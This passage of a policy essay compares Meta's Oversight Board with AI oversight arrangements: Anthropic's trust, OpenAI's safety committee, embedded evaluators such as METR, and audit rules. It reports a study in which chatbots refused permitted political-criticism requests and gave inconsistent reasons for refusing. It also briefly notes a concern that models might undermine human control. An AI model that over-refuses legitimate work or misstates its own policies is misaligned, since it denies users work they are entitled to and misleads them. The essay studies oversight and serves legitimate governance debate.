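- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, who can be removed only for cause
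- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change
- a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both

The Board's history shows a gap in the first condition. Meta could not take back its payments, but the Board still had only about two years of funding left by December 2026. An AI company could meet the condition with a single year's budget. The condition would be safer if it specified how many years the money must cover and how far in advance the company must renew it.

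Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to apply standards that the company cannot change at will. They would accept international human rights law, which no company can change, or a company's own published commitments, such as Meta's community standards or a corporate constitution. But Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025 without consulting the Board, so a company's own rules meet this requirement only if the company gives up the power to rewrite them alone.

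Anthropic has published a constitution setting out principles for how its Claude models should behave. Yoshino and Lemos cite Suzanne Nossel's criticism that it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. If Claude refuses a request that the constitution appears to allow, the user has no outside body to appeal to. A body like the Board could hear such complaints fairly easily, because it would be comparing one decision with a written rule.

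### Objections to an AI oversight board

On a podcast with colleagues, Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, doubted that any group of overseers would have the expertise to oversee AI. Overseers can fairly easily recognise a post that urges a persecuted group to kill themselves, but deciding whether a company should release an AI agent that might replace 10,000 workers within days is much harder. Frazier deliberately exaggerated his example, but the Board's members are mostly lawyers and public figures, and they could not use human rights law or courtroom procedure to predict how the agent would behave.

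It is also unclear how many boards there should be. After competitors refused to join the Oversight Board, Yoshino concluded that a body founded by one company cannot later recruit the others. That leaves a separate board for each company or a joint one that all of them fund from the start. He prefers joint funding, but with more than one body, because he thinks no single group should have so much power.

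Kate Klonick contrasted the Board, which protects people's right to speak, with AI companies, which have mostly tried to change who controls the company because they worry about the safety of humanity as a whole. She recalled that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but employees revolted, Altman returned and most of the board was replaced. Legal control of a company may therefore have little effect if its staff and investors refuse to accept a decision. Yoshino replied that AI needs both approaches, since rights depend on who has the power to enforce them.

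Yoshino worried most that AI companies would not create anything like the Board until they had a crisis like Facebook's. He did not think allegations of chatbots encouraging suicide had been enough. Within weeks of the podcast, after several incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators into its offices. Yoshino was therefore right that companies respond to trouble, but Anthropic chose technical inspectors instead of a board of judges.

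### The Board's study of AI models

The Oversight Board tested some of other companies' products while Meta was still deciding whether to let it work for those companies. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) examined ten large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers asked each model to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. They sent the requests from Australia through ordinary commercial services that ran mostly on American servers.

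The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro would not write a protest flyer about the King of Thailand, citing the country's law against insulting the monarchy. When asked about Xi Jinping, some models said they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, but later produced a flyer attacking Donald Trump or King Charles.

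The Board also asked the models for their opinions of governments. The models refused about equally often for both groups of countries, but when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protests if the government was restrictive, usually citing the danger to protesters rather than any merit in the government. That might be sensible advice for someone in Bangkok, but the requests came from Australia, where the law protects such criticism.

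The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. They might have absorbed the pattern from their training data, or a company might have restricted them on purpose. The Board points out that the models' own explanations are unreliable. The study used only a small number of prompts, and models change quickly. Claude Opus 4, one of the models the Board quotes, was more than a year old when the study came out.

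The Board recommended that AI companies disclose government requests affecting their models and tell users when a legal restriction or outside pressure has shaped an answer. Four of the five companies have never agreed to answer the Board, and Meta's promises cover the Board's rulings and accompanying advice, not a study like this one. The Board needed no one's permission for the study, which made it freer than the academics who worked with Meta in 2020. But finding the cause would have required access to information about how the companies trained the models.

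### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main experiment in outside control is also a trust, and Noah Feldman, who proposed the Oversight Board, worked on it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors, whereas Meta's trust holds money to pay the Oversight Board's members.

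Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic announced a later appointment, it explained that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Frazier found odd for a body with "long-term" in its name. Frazier also said that oversight with the wrong incentives becomes "governance theater".

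The trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, which on paper gives it more power over Anthropic than the Oversight Board has ever had over Meta. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that one of the four seats was vacant in October 2026, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by other stockholders. If the six split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break the tie. The trust's directors could also vote differently from one another, since the trust does not direct their votes.

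Stockholders can override the trust, though outsiders do not know exactly how. Yoshino and Lemos complained in July that its governing agreement was secret, and it was still unpublished in early October. The lawyers who helped design the trust say that a large enough majority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe", and that the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the lawyers' account gives the right to enforce the agreement to the company and to certain large, long-standing stockholders, but not to the public.

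Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may weaken the trust further. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before such a sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together would be able to overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only once enough founders had left.

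Meta published its trust agreement, and the Oversight Board publishes every ruling. Anthropic has published neither its trust agreement nor the trustees' decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do, such as going ahead with a dangerous release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI relies on a committee of its own directors. In September 2024 the company said its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would review major models and could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserved the committee's power to halt a release.

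The committee can stop OpenAI from launching a model, so it has much more power than the Oversight Board, whose rulings cannot stop Meta from launching a product. But the committee's members are directors who owe duties to OpenAI, and managers brief them on the models they review. The committee also has no duty to publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The two attorneys general are the most independent part of OpenAI's oversight, because they work for the public and OpenAI cannot dismiss them.

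### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would be about $200 million a year, nearly seven times the Oversight Board's estimated budget. But the money is for "building capacity", so it may pay for much more than evaluating Anthropic.

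Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the same announcement calls pooled or government funding preferable, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, says that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they assess. Accenture does not fit that description well. With annual revenue of around $70 billion, it could survive losing the contract, but the managers running this project might still worry about losing it.

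METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has a better claim to financial independence. It has long relied on donations and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see.

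Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what information falls into them. Meta has a similar advantage when the Oversight Board asks it for information.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for financial auditors.

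Gyges is right about the comparison with banking. A bank examiner works for the state and has legal powers, and the bank cannot remove her. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it chose. But METR does not need Anthropic's money, so it could survive losing access and tell the public why, which makes it safer in that respect than the Oversight Board.

OpenAI followed in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announced agreements with four organisations that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delay matters more here than for the Board, because a warning about a new model is much less useful after millions of people have started using it.

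### The redacted report

The arrangement at Anthropic soon faced a test when METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the increase came from using AI to do research. The finding matters because a company whose AI helps build better AI might move too fast for anyone to supervise.

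Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

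METR had been able to publish much more earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The autumn study went deeper into Anthropic's methods, which are more valuable to competitors, and this probably explains much of the difference. If so, evaluators may be able to publish the least about subjects where disclosure would hurt a company most.

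On 27 November a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on 4 December, though White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on its behalf that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, arguing that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

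Byrne's request is reasonable, although committees sometimes leak. Outsiders have difficulty judging whether the redactions in the METR report protect trade secrets, just as they had difficulty judging Facebook's privacy arguments against sharing data with academics. An official with the right to read the full report could check each redaction without revealing any trade secrets to Anthropic's competitors.

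### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees to speak freely to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". As the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

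The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reason to control how its confidential information is shared, even with an evaluator it trusts, and a researcher might break such a rule while raising a real concern. But an employee who has read about the case could easily decide to answer an evaluator's questions and volunteer nothing. Michael Wagner heard much the same about Meta's researchers during the 2020 election studies.

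AI companies could reduce this risk by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those rules. Evaluators should have a copy and be free to report any breach. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors about a month after the dismissals, so they began work when its staff had particular reason to want such a promise.

### The arrangements compared

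The five questions used to judge the Oversight Board also apply to the newer arrangements:

| | Who pays? | Who appoints? | Who controls information? | Who sets the remit? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The Board, with approval from trustees Meta selects | Meta | A public charter that neither side can change alone | Meta, by not renewing the money |
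| Anthropic's trust | Unclear, but trustees hold no stake | Trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Unclear, as the agreement is secret | The same secret agreement | A large enough majority of stockholders can change its powers |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI | OpenAI's directors | OpenAI's managers | OpenAI, within commitments to two states | OpenAI, within the same commitments |
| METR at Anthropic | Mainly donors | Anthropic chose METR | METR sees a great deal, but Anthropic can redact it | Anthropic's access terms | Anthropic |
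| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic chose Accenture | No agreed standard | The two companies | Anthropic, by ending the contract |
| OpenAI's assessors | Unclear | OpenAI chose all four | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | OpenAI and each assessor | OpenAI, by ending access |

The evaluators have much better access than the Oversight Board but are weaker on nearly everything else. No AI company has promised to obey them or to answer their recommendations by a deadline. METR knows a great deal about Anthropic but had to leave out most of its best evidence. The Board can publish almost all its reasoning, although it knows fairly little about Meta.

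### How far the comparison holds

Meta can mostly reverse the mistaken removal of a post by restoring it, though the user loses something in the meantime, especially if the post was about a protest. An AI company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can never recover every copy. If someone then uses the model to help design a biological weapon, a ruling six months later will be useless. Decisions like this need an overseer that acts before the release and can delay it, a power that OpenAI's committee has but the outside evaluators lack.

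Many other decisions by AI companies resemble content moderation more closely, such as a chatbot's refusal to write a political flyer or a company's ban on a customer's account. An appeals body would suit these decisions well, because errors are numerous, the company can usually correct them, and a published ruling could help with the next case. It could also become a distraction if the company pointed to thousands of well-handled appeals whenever someone asked about its most dangerous models.

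The Oversight Board could also apply human rights law, a standard Meta had not written. Yoshino values this law because many countries built it over decades, whereas he finds a company's talk of ethics too subjective. Human rights law would help an AI board decide whether a model should criticise the King of Thailand, but it offers little help in estimating the chance that a model will evade its developers' control.

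AI safety has no equivalent body of rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the science and about the evaluators' independence.

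Cotra therefore wants evaluators to behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, academics could help set the standards, and outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She wrote this in September, six weeks before METR's report on Anthropic appeared with most of the best evidence removed. By her standard, readers had to rely on METR's judgement far more than they should.

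The Board's experience supports her. Douek could criticise its reasoning only because it published its opinions. If the opinions had been secret, she would have known only that twenty distinguished people had approved or rejected Meta's decisions.

Technical skill and access are much more useful to an AI evaluator than the trappings of a court. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She added that evaluators need to test the software around a model, because good software can make a weak model outperform a stronger one. An eminent panel that saw only a company's summary could easily miss these issues. A panel might still help judge disputes between evaluators and companies, such as whether a redaction is justified.

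### Audits by promise and by law

Governments have begun to expect companies to make these voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported that, according to a White House statement on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Meta had been cutting the Oversight Board's budget before it agreed to have outsiders check its AI.

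Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the government's displeasure, much as Meta would if it defied the Board.

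Illinois goes further with a law signed in July 2026, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The requirement begins in 2028. It will stop a company from ending oversight altogether when it loses interest, a possibility that was the Oversight Board's main weakness in 2026, but it will not by itself make the auditor independent.

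Suppose five firms are qualified to audit an AI company, and four of them would judge its safeguards inadequate. If the company can choose, it will hire the fifth and pass. If a regulator picks at random, the company will fail four times in five. All five firms can be honest in both cases. If companies keep choosing their auditors, the four strict firms will notice they are losing business and may begin to change their minds.

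An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, suggests this is a serious problem in practice. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers made all these changes together, so the result does not show how much each one contributed. Auditors of AI models would also be harder to check, since nobody can yet measure a model's danger as reliably as the smoke from a chimney.

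The company can still pay, provided it does not control who receives the money. A state could charge every large developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. Anthropic has said it prefers pooled or government funding, and has set itself a 15 December deadline to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Because Anthropic has an interest in the answer, the details to check in its proposal are who picks the evaluator and who decides on redactions.

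Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement, which lets the FTC reject the outside assessor, is a partial model. A similar rule for AI could let the company nominate an auditor, subject to a regulator's veto. It could also require the auditor to send the regulator the full report, including anything the company had removed from the public version. METR could then keep Anthropic's trade secrets out of its public report while still disclosing them to the regulator.
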